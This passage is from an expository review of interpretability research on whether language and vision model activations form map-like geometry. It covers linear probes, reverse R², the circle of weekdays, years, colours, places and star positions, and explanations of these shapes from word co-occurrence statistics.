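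Low scores rule out a linear world model but not other kinds of order. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a factor faithfully encoded along a curve also scores low. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, and nothing else affects its activations. Reverse R² is about 0.33 if the researcher numbers the days from 0 to 6, but 1 if the researcher describes each day by the sine and cosine of its angle. The activations are the same in both cases, and they preserve the cyclic order of the days.

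### Simulated networks and vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried their tests in a simulation where they knew the factors, which were two numbers between −1 and 1. They passed these numbers through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a two-layer network. They compared networks that kept their random weights with networks trained so that a weighted sum could recover each number. Some training runs used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They then applied the tests to six pretrained vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models but take images instead of text.

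| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Simulation, trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Simulation, random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Six vision transformers, pretrained | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The same six with random weights | 0.45 to 0.74 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

In the simulation, a random network about 100 units wide already has a forward R² close to 1, so a linear probe can't distinguish it from a trained one. Reverse R² separates random from trained networks at every width. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because the readout needs large weights to read a factor from a direction in which activations vary only slightly. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so, on their account, training moves the factors into directions with more variance. The other two tests were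 less reliable in wide networks. At a width of 1,024, spectral concentration reached 0.71 even with random weights.

The vision models were given 10,000 artificial scenes in each of two styles, underwater and American West. The factors were the 12 position coordinates of four people and two animals. Forward R² was very high, but the positions accounted for only 26% to 38% of the variance that the ceiling allows, compared with 4% to 5% in the random versions. Within the DINOv3 family, the positions were easier to decode from the largest model than from the smallest (forward R² of 0.914 against 0.855) but accounted for a smaller share of its variance (reverse R² of 0.169 against 0.257).

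Pretraining also improved transfer between the styles. For a medium-sized DINOv3, the correlation between estimated and true positions across styles was 0.65 with pretrained weights and 0.23 with random weights, compared with 0.91 and 0.51 within a style. The exception was CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, where pretraining hardly improved transfer (0.34, compared with 0.31 for random weights).

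Results for real photographs were much like those for the artificial scenes. On 40 face attributes, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and models with random weights reached 7% to 11%. But on 3D Shapes, a set of single-object images, a DINOv3 with random weights had a reverse R² of 0.67, and the pretrained version had only 0.11. A few simple factors account for most of the differences among such images, and the raw pixels alone score 0.84, so a random network whose activations stay close to its input can score highly without having learned anything. The comparison also depended on how the factors were coded, and the pretrained version scored slightly higher than the random one when Kutluozen and colleagues treated every factor as a simple number.

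All of these are vision models, and the figures for language models may be quite different. Latitude would probably have a low reverse R² in any language model, since an activation for "Cairo" also has to carry information about Egypt, history, grammar and the rest of the sentence. A low reverse R² would be evidence against the claim that the activations as a whole are laid out like a map, but they could still contain an analog representation of latitude, just as the height of the liquid in a thermometer still represents temperature if the liquid's colour changes.

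### What survives a linear change of the space

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) approach the hypothesis by asking which changes to the activations a linear probe cannot detect. If we replace every activation x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and replace the probe's weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw, every reading stays the same because the two changes cancel in the weighted sum. Linear decodability therefore does not establish any property of the activations that such a change can alter.

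In the three-point example, dividing the second coordinate by 1,000 moves the activations to (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0). The probe with weights (1, 0) still outputs 0, 1 and 2, but the nearest neighbour of 0 is now 1, and reverse R² rises from 0.0003 to about 0.997. The two arrangements are equally good evidence for linear decodability, although only the second looks like a number line.

| Change to the activations | Linear decodability | Straight lines | Angles and nearest neighbours | Distances |
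|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or shift | same | same | same | same |
| Uniform enlargement | same | same | same | different |
| Any other invertible linear change | same | same | can differ | can differ |

A probe with a penalty on large weights is slightly sensitive to these changes because it favours directions with high variance. For a medium-sized DINOv3 with random weights, Kutluozen and colleagues found a forward R² of 0.33 under a fixed penalty and 0.66 when they tuned the penalty to the data. Some of the information that seemed to be missing was in directions with little variance.

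An accurate linear probe does establish some structure. The probe's direction puts the activations in the right order, and differences along it are proportional to differences in the quantity. It also sets a minimum distance between activations. If the probe is exact, then for two activations x₁ and x₂ with values z₁ and z₂,

|z₁ − z₂| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. Activations that are close together must therefore have similar values, at least if the weights are not too large. Kulvicki argued that any readable smooth representation needs this match between nearby vehicles and nearby contents. The reverse doesn't follow. The values 0 and 1 are similar, but their activations in the original example are 100 units apart.

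If one probe accurately estimates latitude and another longitude, a plot of their estimates will look like a map of the world, even though the activations could be arranged in almost any way in the thousands of dimensions that the probes ignore. Showing that cities close together on the ground also have activations close together in the model therefore requires a separate measurement. On Maley's account, the probes' two weighted sums might be enough for analog representation if they count as natural magnitudes, since each rises with the quantity it represents.

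A related mistake is to treat the probe's weights as the direction in which the model's activations change. In the three-point example, going from 0 to 1 changes the activation by (1, 100), but the probe's weights are (1, 0). Adding the weights to the activation for 0 gives (1, 0), for which the probe outputs 1, although it is 100 units from the model's own activation for 1. Yao and colleagues show that the two kinds of vector change differently under a linear transformation of the activations, so comparing them requires a choice of how to measure lengths and angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, gives a formal account of how probing and steering are connected. The survey by Lee and colleagues explains that this account depends on a particular choice of this kind.

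In some parts of a transformer, the model's behaviour doesn't determine the distances between vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that applying an invertible matrix to the final activations, and adjusting the output vectors to compensate, leaves every next-token probability unchanged. Yao and colleagues make the same point about the queries and keys inside an attention head, where only the dot products matter. In the residual stream, the model's rescaling steps depend on the length of the whole activation, so most linear changes would alter the output. There is therefore more reason to think that distances there are part of how the model works.

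Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the distances among the resulting model's activations are facts about that model. But they argue that researchers should show that the same geometry appears across training runs before attributing it to anything more general than a single run.

### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can also score poorly when the activations contain the answer. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output map. The model reached an accuracy of about 95%, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. The nonlinear network could recover the answer from the activations, while no weighted sum could recover it well. In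 other runs, the model arranged its representations of the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong property. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes an experiment with Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black or white. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so a weighted sum can't recover the colour from separate directions for ownership and turn.

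Weekdays spaced evenly around a circle are a milder case. The best weighted sum for predicting the day numbers 0 to 6 has an R² of only about 0.66, because the numbering jumps from 6 to 0 between Sunday and Monday, which are adjacent on the circle. Probes for the sine and cosine of each day's angle would have an R² of 1, so a researcher who probed only for the day numbers might wrongly conclude that the model represents weekdays only roughly.

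A linear probe can fail even when the linear representation hypothesis is true. A model may store many more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. A probe for one feature then also picks up a little of every other active feature. Garg and colleagues asked how many coordinates a model needs for its features to be recoverable if at most k of them are active at once. The number grows roughly in proportion to k if any method of recovering them is allowed, but roughly in proportion to k² if the method must be linear. When a model has more coordinates than the first number but fewer than the second, it can store every feature as a direction that a nonlinear method can recover but linear probes can't recover reliably.

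### Why next-word training produces linear codes

Linear probes could have failed far more often than they do, since most of a transformer's layers are nonlinear. Part of the explanation lies in the output map. A model's probability for a token y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is the token's output vector. After the words "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore

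log [p(king) / p(queen)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so whatever the model has learned about these odds must be linearly readable from the last layer. For example, if the odds of "cold" against "mild" in sentences about winter rose steadily with a city's latitude, a weighted sum of the last layer's activation would have to track latitude in those sentences.

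*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a theory for concepts that are either present or absent. It showed that if a concept shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other concepts are, the differences within pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" are parallel, except in a part of the space that the odds don't determine. It also showed, in a simplified problem, that gradient descent, the usual training method, pushes these differences towards the same direction even without that condition.

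*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) proposes an explanation for why some properties become easier to read than others. It argues that when a model has too few dimensions to preserve everything that might help, next-token training favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, priority depends on the product of the two, so a distinction that matters in one context in ten can take priority over one that is three times as useful but matters in only one in a hundred. In the general case, the theory applies to a set of directions taken together, not to individually named features. In synthetic tests, trained transformers and pretrained language models, the directions the theory picked out became the most linearly readable.

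Two other findings fit this account. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that models learn the most important patterns of word co-occurrence first. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports that the relation between countries and capitals, which often appear together in text, has a linear form in two language models, while the relation between companies and their chief executives does not.

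Saurez and colleagues offer an architectural explanation. Attention heads pass information on through the linear matrices V and O, so later components need information in linear form throughout the model, not only at the output. Their central theorem states that any feature read through a linear map must occupy the same directions in every context. The theorem shows less than it seems to, because its definition of such a feature already requires linear decodability. Their modular arithmetic experiment is better evidence, because a nonlinear output network allowed the model to use codes that a linear probe could not read. But feed-forward blocks also read information nonlinearly, so the architecture alone does not rule out nonlinear codes in the middle of a model.

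The theory of next-word training is also weakest for the middle layers. The mathematical results of Jiang and colleagues concern the final layer, but most experiments find the clearest linear codes in the middle of the network. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists this gap as an open problem.

None of these accounts predicts that distances among whole activations will match distances in the world. Their arguments are about weighted sums, which an invertible linear change preserves even when it alters distances. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent can place independent concepts at nearly right angles, which would give angles some meaning. But random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so finding such angles in a trained model is weak evidence that training produced them.

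## Maps, timelines and colour spaces found in activations

Even when a linear probe is accurate, the distances between whole activations could be almost anything, so researchers have to measure the arrangement of activations directly to find out whether it resembles a map. The arrangement can match the world more or less closely. Activations for years preserve *order* if a path through them passes 1940, 1950 and 1960 in that sequence. They preserve *neighbourhoods* if the activations closest to the one for 1950 are those for nearby years. They preserve *metric distance* if the gap between 1940 and 1960 is twice the gap between 1940 and 1950.

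### Measuring an arrangement

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Many published pictures of circles and curves plot activations along the first two or three of these directions. The method never uses the correct answers, so a map in such a plot does not come from the researcher's knowledge of geography. But the plot can miss a map that lies in directions with little variance. Flat plots can also mislead. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that activations for the months, which look like a circle in two dimensions, also bend through a third.

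Representational similarity analysis compares two lists of distances. For each pair of items, one list gives the distance between their activations and the other gives the distance between the items themselves. The analysis does not use directions. The invented activations for Oslo, Cairo and Quito from the first section can serve as an example.

| Pair | Distance on the ground | Distance between activations |
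|---|---|---|
| Oslo and Cairo | 3,650 km | 4.6 |
| Oslo and Quito | 10,000 km | 5.7 |
| Cairo and Quito | 11,900 km | 4.2 |

A common score, Kendall's τ, compares two rows at a time and checks whether the same row has the larger distance in both columns. This is true for the first two rows but not for the other two combinations, so τ = (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Complete agreement would give 1 and complete reversal −1. The linear probe in the first section predicted latitude from these same activations with an R² of 0.99. Three items are too few for a real study, but 18 items give 153 pairs and 11,628 comparisons. Because τ uses only ranks, it measures whether closer items have closer activations, not whether the distances are proportional.

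Straight-line distances between activations can be misleading if the activations lie on a curved surface, or manifold. When someone rolls up a sheet of paper, points on adjacent layers become close in a straight line but remain far apart along the paper. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses such cases to argue that distances within the surface reveal more about a network's computations. However, this depends on which part of the network uses the activations. An attention head computes dot products, which change when the sheet is rolled up even though distances along it do not.

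Modell and colleagues estimate distances along a surface by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. A few noisy activations can create a false shortcut, so this method sometimes needs manual correction.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a proposed shape instead. The shape specifies an ideal distance dᵢⱼ for each pair of items, such as the distance between two dates on a circle. They then fit a matrix W that projects the activations into a few dimensions so that their distances come close to the ideal ones, and score the result on held-out items:

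stress = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Lower stress means a better fit, so researchers can compare a circle with a line or a set of clusters. Dates best fitted a circle and durations best fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but several shapes often had nearly the same stress. Because the method learns W, low stress does not show whether the full distances between activations match the shape, and neither does a good probe score.

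### When distances between activations have a meaning

Modell and colleagues also offer a theory of how distances in activation space could reflect distances among the things represented. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. For years, the distance could be the number of years between them, and for dates, the number of days between them going the shorter way round the calendar. The theory concerns only the part of an activation that encodes the feature, rescaled to length one. It makes two assumptions.

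1. Each value has its own vector, and the vector changes continuously with the value.
2. For nearby values z and z′, the cosine similarity of their vectors (the dot product, since both have length one) depends only on the distance d between the values. It equals g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases as d grows from zero.

Under the first assumption alone, a range of years must form an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, and the calendar must form a closed loop. The years and dates can be spaced in any way along them.

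The second assumption fixes the spacing. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since a vector's similarity with itself is 1, the similarity for a small d is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the negative slope of g at zero. The squared distance is therefore about −2g′(0)d². Taking the square root, a small change of size d moves the vector by √(−2g′(0)) × d, whatever the starting value. Any longer path consists of many such steps, which gives the theorem:

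length of path in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path among the values

On a circle of radius 1, for example, the similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, g′(0) is −1/2, and the constant is 1. The theorem predicts distance along the circle, which is proportional to the angle, rather than straight-line distance. Opposite points are 3.14 units apart along the circle but only 2 units apart in a straight line.

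The second assumption, that equal small differences count equally everywhere, already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem extends it from short steps to long paths, but does not explain why a model would satisfy the assumption.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years of the twentieth century in GPT2-small, a language model from 2019. They took activations from layer 7 and isolated the part that encodes the year with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so the distances did not match the calendar. The fit was much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year). On this scale, the decade from 1989 to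 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

Modell and colleagues studied an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. After they reduced the vectors to a few dimensions, the arrangement of dates of the year matched circular calendar distances with a correlation of 0.97. The match was weaker for colours.

The logarithmic scale brings back a mild form of Newman's problem. The points may not lie in order along a curve, but if they do, a researcher can always find some scale that fits their spacing. A logarithmic scale with a constant taken from the model's release date is much less arbitrary than one chosen only to fit the spacing. Still, Modell and colleagues chose it after the ordinary calendar had failed, and a better test would be to predict the spacing in a model released in another year.

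The theory suggests why a model might represent years along a curve instead of a straight line. If z, the year's position in the century, runs from 0 to 1 along a straight line, any weighted sum of coordinates either rises or falls steadily, so none can be highest in the middle of the century. If the model also stores z² along another direction, the sum z − z² peaks at 0.5. Curving the line through more dimensions lets a linear readout compute more functions of the year.

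### Colours

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied similarity analysis to colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, models trained on text to fill in missing words or spot replaced ones. They took the 18 most common names that 51 English speakers gave to 330 colour samples, and calculated each name's average position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. They then averaged each word's activations over 366 simple sentences about objects of that colour, and compared the similarities between these averages with the similarities between the CIELAB positions.

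The match was modest. In BERT's best layer, τ was 0.24, so the two lists agreed on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. With sentences sampled from the web, τ reached 0.26. But fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

The agreement came from broad groups of colours. In both spaces, the colours nearest to violet included purple, lavender, pink and orange, and the furthest included olive and black. Abdou and colleagues found that the order of colours within such groups did not consistently match, so the activations preserved which colours were roughly near each other, but not their exact order or distances.

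A second method seemed to give a much stronger result, but its high scores may mostly reflect the fact that people give similar names to similar colours. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to CIELAB and subtracted its score on shuffled colours, which left up to 0.76 for BERT and 0.70 to 0.72 for simple word counts. To get a vector for each of the 330 colour samples, they averaged the vectors of the names people had given it, so a sample that half the speakers called blue and half called turquoise was halfway between the two words. With 18 words and many more dimensions, a linear map can generally send each word to any colour, and it then sends each average of words to the matching average of colours. Random vectors for the 18 words would allow nearly the same map. Shuffling the colours also breaks the link between similar names and similar colours, so subtracting the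 shuffled score does not remove the effect of that link.

The way people use colour words also affected the activations. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched the perceptual space less well.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark used much larger datasets and relied mainly on probes. They ran each name through Llama-2, recorded the activation at its last token, and used it to predict coordinates or dates. The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

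| Dataset | Names | R² | Proximity error | Error when the whole block is held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
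| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

A name's proximity error is the share of other names whose estimated positions are closer to its true position than its own estimate is. Random guessing gives 0.5. Small neural networks did hardly better than linear probes on any of the datasets.

The last column tests the rival explanation that the model represents only which country a place is in, and that the probe learns from its training data where each country is. If the country features were unrelated, a probe trained without any French cities could not place Paris better than chance. The error for held-out countries roughly doubled but stayed well below chance level. Their cities usually appeared in the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because features for larger regions, such as Scandinavia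 or the Mediterranean, could produce the same result.

They also limited the probe to the principal components of the activations. As they added components, the order of the estimates became accurate with far fewer components than the coordinates did. Rough geographical order is therefore among the larger differences between activations, though the first few components mostly separated types of entity, such as cities from natural landmarks.

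Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran two of these experiments with fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. They predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with 0.42 to 0.57, well below Llama-2 but far above zero. Part of the gap arises because an average of words cannot identify which person or place a name refers to. When Barenholtz used fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, they matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on years of death. (Such vectors were available for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures.)

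Barenholtz separated coarse from fine structure by subtracting each country's average from both the true and estimated positions and correlating what remained. All the representations, including those of the language models, ordered places poorly within countries and figures poorly within centuries. Most of the language models' advantage came from assigning names to the right country or century. A probe can have a high R² on world places by getting the country right, because most of the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries.

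The models in this comparison were small, and Barenholtz did not analyse the places in the United States. Within that one country, the largest Llama-2 model reached an R² of 0.864, although part of this may come from recognizing states in the same way. In New York City, R² was only 0.359. The results are good evidence that the activations preserve geographical order at the scale of continents and countries, and perhaps states. Linear probes leave open whether the activations also preserve metric distance.

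### The night sky

The arrangement of the activations is easier to separate from the coordinates people write down when the objects lie on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, used 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects such as galaxies. They placed each name in 25 unfinished sentences about what is near it, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activation at the last token in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

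They predicted each object's position on a sphere using a linear map from the top principal components, fitted on the other 187 objects. In six of the models, the best scores were an R² of 65% to 85% and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Two random points on a sphere are typically 90 degrees apart. A constellation has a radius of about 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions were often off by roughly one constellation.

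Astronomers usually record positions on a flat grid, with right ascension and declination in place of longitude and latitude. Two stars on either side of the line where 360 degrees meets 0 are close together in the sky but at opposite edges of the chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich estimated how much each coordinate of the sphere and of the flat chart contributed to the squared distances between activations in the top eight components. Right ascension as a flat coordinate made a zero or negative contribution, while the sphere's coordinates contributed strongly. This is better evidence for a spherical arrangement than the accuracy of the linear map, because it uses distances the researchers had not fitted to the sky. The activations preserved neighbourhoods and, to some extent, straight-line distances through the sphere.

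The sphere also depended on the prompt, and almost disappeared from the top eight components with generic prompts such as "X was named after". At the last token of a prompt about proximity, the model is about to name something nearby, and objects in the same part of the sky share many plausible answers. For example, "Orion" could follow a prompt about either Betelgeuse or Rigel. Some of the spherical arrangement may therefore come from overlapping next-word predictions, in which case it would be a map of likely answers to one kind of question.

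The map also does not explain how accurately the models can locate objects in the sky. When allowed to reason before answering, several models gave the coordinates of most stars and other non-constellation objects to within one degree. These included gpt-oss-120b, the model in which the sphere was hardest to find.

Tiblias and colleagues found that the arrangement of dates also depends on the question. After a passage giving three people's birthdays, asking who came first produced a circular arrangement of activations at the end of the prompt, while asking who was born in spring produced clusters. They also found that, in three small models, activations for cities fitted a sphere better than a flat map or a cylinder. The margin was narrow, but the result weakens Berdnikov and Liokumovich's suggestion that theirs is the first curved surface of this kind.

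### Estimated means and spreads

A model could associate the names of stars and cities with stored facts. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) instead studied quantities that Llama-3.2 has to work out from the prompt. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that curve in mean and spread. They analysed the activations at the commas between the numbers. A comma starts with the same word vector in every list, so information about the mean can reach its activations only through attention.

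When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the spread stayed at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the spread alone produced another. Linear probes that chose among nine means were 87% accurate in the first layer and 99% accurate in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only on similar means and got worse on more distant ones. No single direction corresponded to a higher mean along the whole curve. These results are evidence that the activations preserve the order of the means and which means are close together, but not that they preserve the distances between them.

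The curvature matters when researchers try to change the model's estimate. Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread had become much too large. Moving along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations kept the spread closer to 100. The straight line leaves the curve, just as the midpoint between the two ends of a semicircle is far from every point on the arc. However, only the conversion into probabilities remains after the last layer, so this experiment cannot show that earlier computations follow the curve.

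The mean and spread also did not behave like independent axes, since adding the change for a new mean to the change for a new spread failed to predict the activations when both differed. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predictions became much more spread out before settling on the new mean, so the model did not simply move along the curve through 400, 500 and 600.

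### How word statistics produce circles and curves

Modell and colleagues assume that nearby values have similar vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this for simple models from how often words occur near each other. The derivation starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give every word a fixed vector and learn only from pairs of words. It has four steps.

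1. For each pair of words i and j, compare the probability Pᵢⱼ of finding them close together with the probability PᵢPⱼ expected by chance. The result is a table with entries Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), which are positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts.
2. Training makes the dot product of the two words' vectors approximate Mᵢⱼ, as far as the number of dimensions allows.
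3. Suppose Mᵢⱼ for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January and February have the same entry as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and find that it holds approximately in Wikipedia.
4. The dot products determine the shape formed by the vectors, apart from rotation and reflection. If they have this symmetry, the coordinates of the months along the principal components are waves that repeat over the year.

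With the four seasons, one can check this by hand. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for adjacent seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, and they lie evenly spaced on a circle. Now suppose opposite seasons occur together slightly more often, and their entry is −0.8. The seasons no longer fit on a flat circle. Spring and autumn rise by about 0.22 along a third direction and summer and winter sink by the same amount. (All four also shift equally along a fourth.)

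For the twelve months, the wave with one cycle per year produces the circle, and faster waves add ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with separation, the size of the wave with n cycles is proportional to

1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is larger the more slowly co-occurrence falls off, on a scale where the year has length 2. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first, which is why the first two principal components look like a clean circle.

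Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. It also explains why a linear probe can recover the year. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, and the error shrinks as the probe uses more components. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that accurate coordinates required more components than rough order did.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For the American states, the strongest components varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. The proofs cover only the word embeddings, so the evidence for Gemma is that its shapes match the predicted ones.

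Some departures from the ideal shapes had identifiable causes. The curve for years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusual number of articles. Gemma splits years into digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar.

One might expect the circle to depend on phrases such as "between March and April". To test this, Karkada and colleagues reset all the entries for pairs of months to the level expected by chance. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together. Real deletion would be more drastic, since it would also change how often the months occur with every other word in those sentences, and they did not retrain a language model on the altered text. If the embeddings had enough dimensions to reproduce the altered table exactly, the months would have no circle. But with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words,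 the circle reappeared with the months in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.)

The months' co-occurrences with other words still contained the information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". The 144 altered entries are a tiny part of a table with 625 million, and embeddings that compress the table keep the large patterns that many words share. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the numbers from one to seventeen were not.

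### Text statistics or the world

This explanation could mean that the activations only mirror patterns in text, and that their resemblance to a map or calendar is a by-product, as Williams worried. It could also mean that these patterns carry the structure of the world into the model. Barenholtz sees the success of fixed word vectors as a challenge to the idea that language models have an internal model of the world, because these vectors involve no computation on the sentence.

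A fixed set of vectors can still be a map, like one printed in an atlas. The word statistics used to explain the vectors also depend on the world. "Ski" and "December" occur together because it snows in December where many English-speaking writers come from. In Karkada and colleagues' account of the deletion test, the time of year is the hidden variable behind these statistics, so the vectors are connected to the seasons, even if only through text.

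The readings predict different results where text differs from the world. Several details reported so far match the text. The expanded spacing of recent years in GPT2-small fits the way people write about the past better than it fits the calendar. The kinks at the world wars and the poor match for colour words in fixed phrases also suggest that the activations follow the text. These details mostly concern spacing. The broad order of years, seasons and countries is the same in the text as in the world, so it does not help us choose between the readings.

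The night sky is a better test. Aries and Libra are on roughly opposite sides of the sky, but people who write about horoscopes often mention them together. If a model placed them far apart, raw co-occurrence could not explain it. Researchers would also have to rule out subtler statistics, since the months formed a circle even without direct co-occurrence. They could train word embeddings on the same text as the language model, subtract what the embeddings predict from the activations, and see whether the remainder still matches positions in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open how well co-occurrence accounts for their sphere.

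An artificial corpus would give more control. Suppose a researcher invents 200 cities and writes texts in which every pair appears together equally often, in similar sentences. Some sentences state the distance and direction from one city to another, and the numbers and directions are equally common for every city. Word embeddings trained on which words appear together would have almost nothing from which to build a map. If a transformer trained on these texts still arranged its activations by location, including for pairs of cities whose distance no sentence had stated, it would have learned the geography from the meaning of the sentences, not just from which words they contain.

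## Whether the weekday circle is continuous

Researchers who find activations in a circle or along a curve always start with a finite number of points and add the smooth line between them. The model may or may not contain anything that corresponds to that line. Researchers have examined this question most closely for the days of the week, and two experiments from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions.

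### Seven clusters in calendar order

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circle with a method that was not specific to weekdays. They applied sparse autoencoders to GPT2-small and Mistral 7B. A sparse autoencoder tends to represent a circle with several directions that each cover part of it, and neighbouring directions are similar. It could use just two perpendicular directions, but almost every point would need both, and training penalizes using many directions at once. They therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In one group, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order.

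They also tested whether two simpler features could replace each shape, which requires features that can vary independently, as latitude and longitude can. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because the horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT2-small, the weekday group ranked ninth on a score based partly on this test.

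Engels and colleagues noted that the days formed seven clusters with nothing between neighbouring ones. To test whether activations could fall between the clusters, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the circle. The activations for the early phrases lay towards the previous day, and those for the late phrases lay towards the next. They concluded that the circle represents time as continuous. But they did not compare these phrases with others, such as "very rainy on Monday", that might shift the activations just as much.

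In another experiment, they moved the activation for a weekday to points across the plane, inside and outside the circle, and recorded which day the model gave in answer to a question about adding days. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. But recording only the top answer divides any plane into regions with sharp borders, so the result is compatible with both a continuous circle and seven separate states.

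### A curve through seven averages

To steer along the circle, researchers need to choose a location for every point on it, including those where they have found no activations. They usually average the activations for each day and join the seven averages with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces. The curve passes exactly through the averages for Monday and Tuesday, but the point halfway along the curve between them comes entirely from interpolation. If the averages were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a spline would put this point almost exactly on the circle, while straight segments would put it 0.90 from the centre. Both pass through all seven averages, so the averages give no reason to prefer one over the other.

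The order of the weekdays around the circle is a real finding, which Karkada and colleagues trace to word statistics. There are 360 ways to join seven points in a closed loop, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, confirmed that the shortest loop was in calendar order for every curve they fitted. But a smooth curve through the weekdays doesn't show that the model represents anything between them, because a spline would run just as smoothly through the averages for seven fruits and would include a point halfway between apples and bananas.

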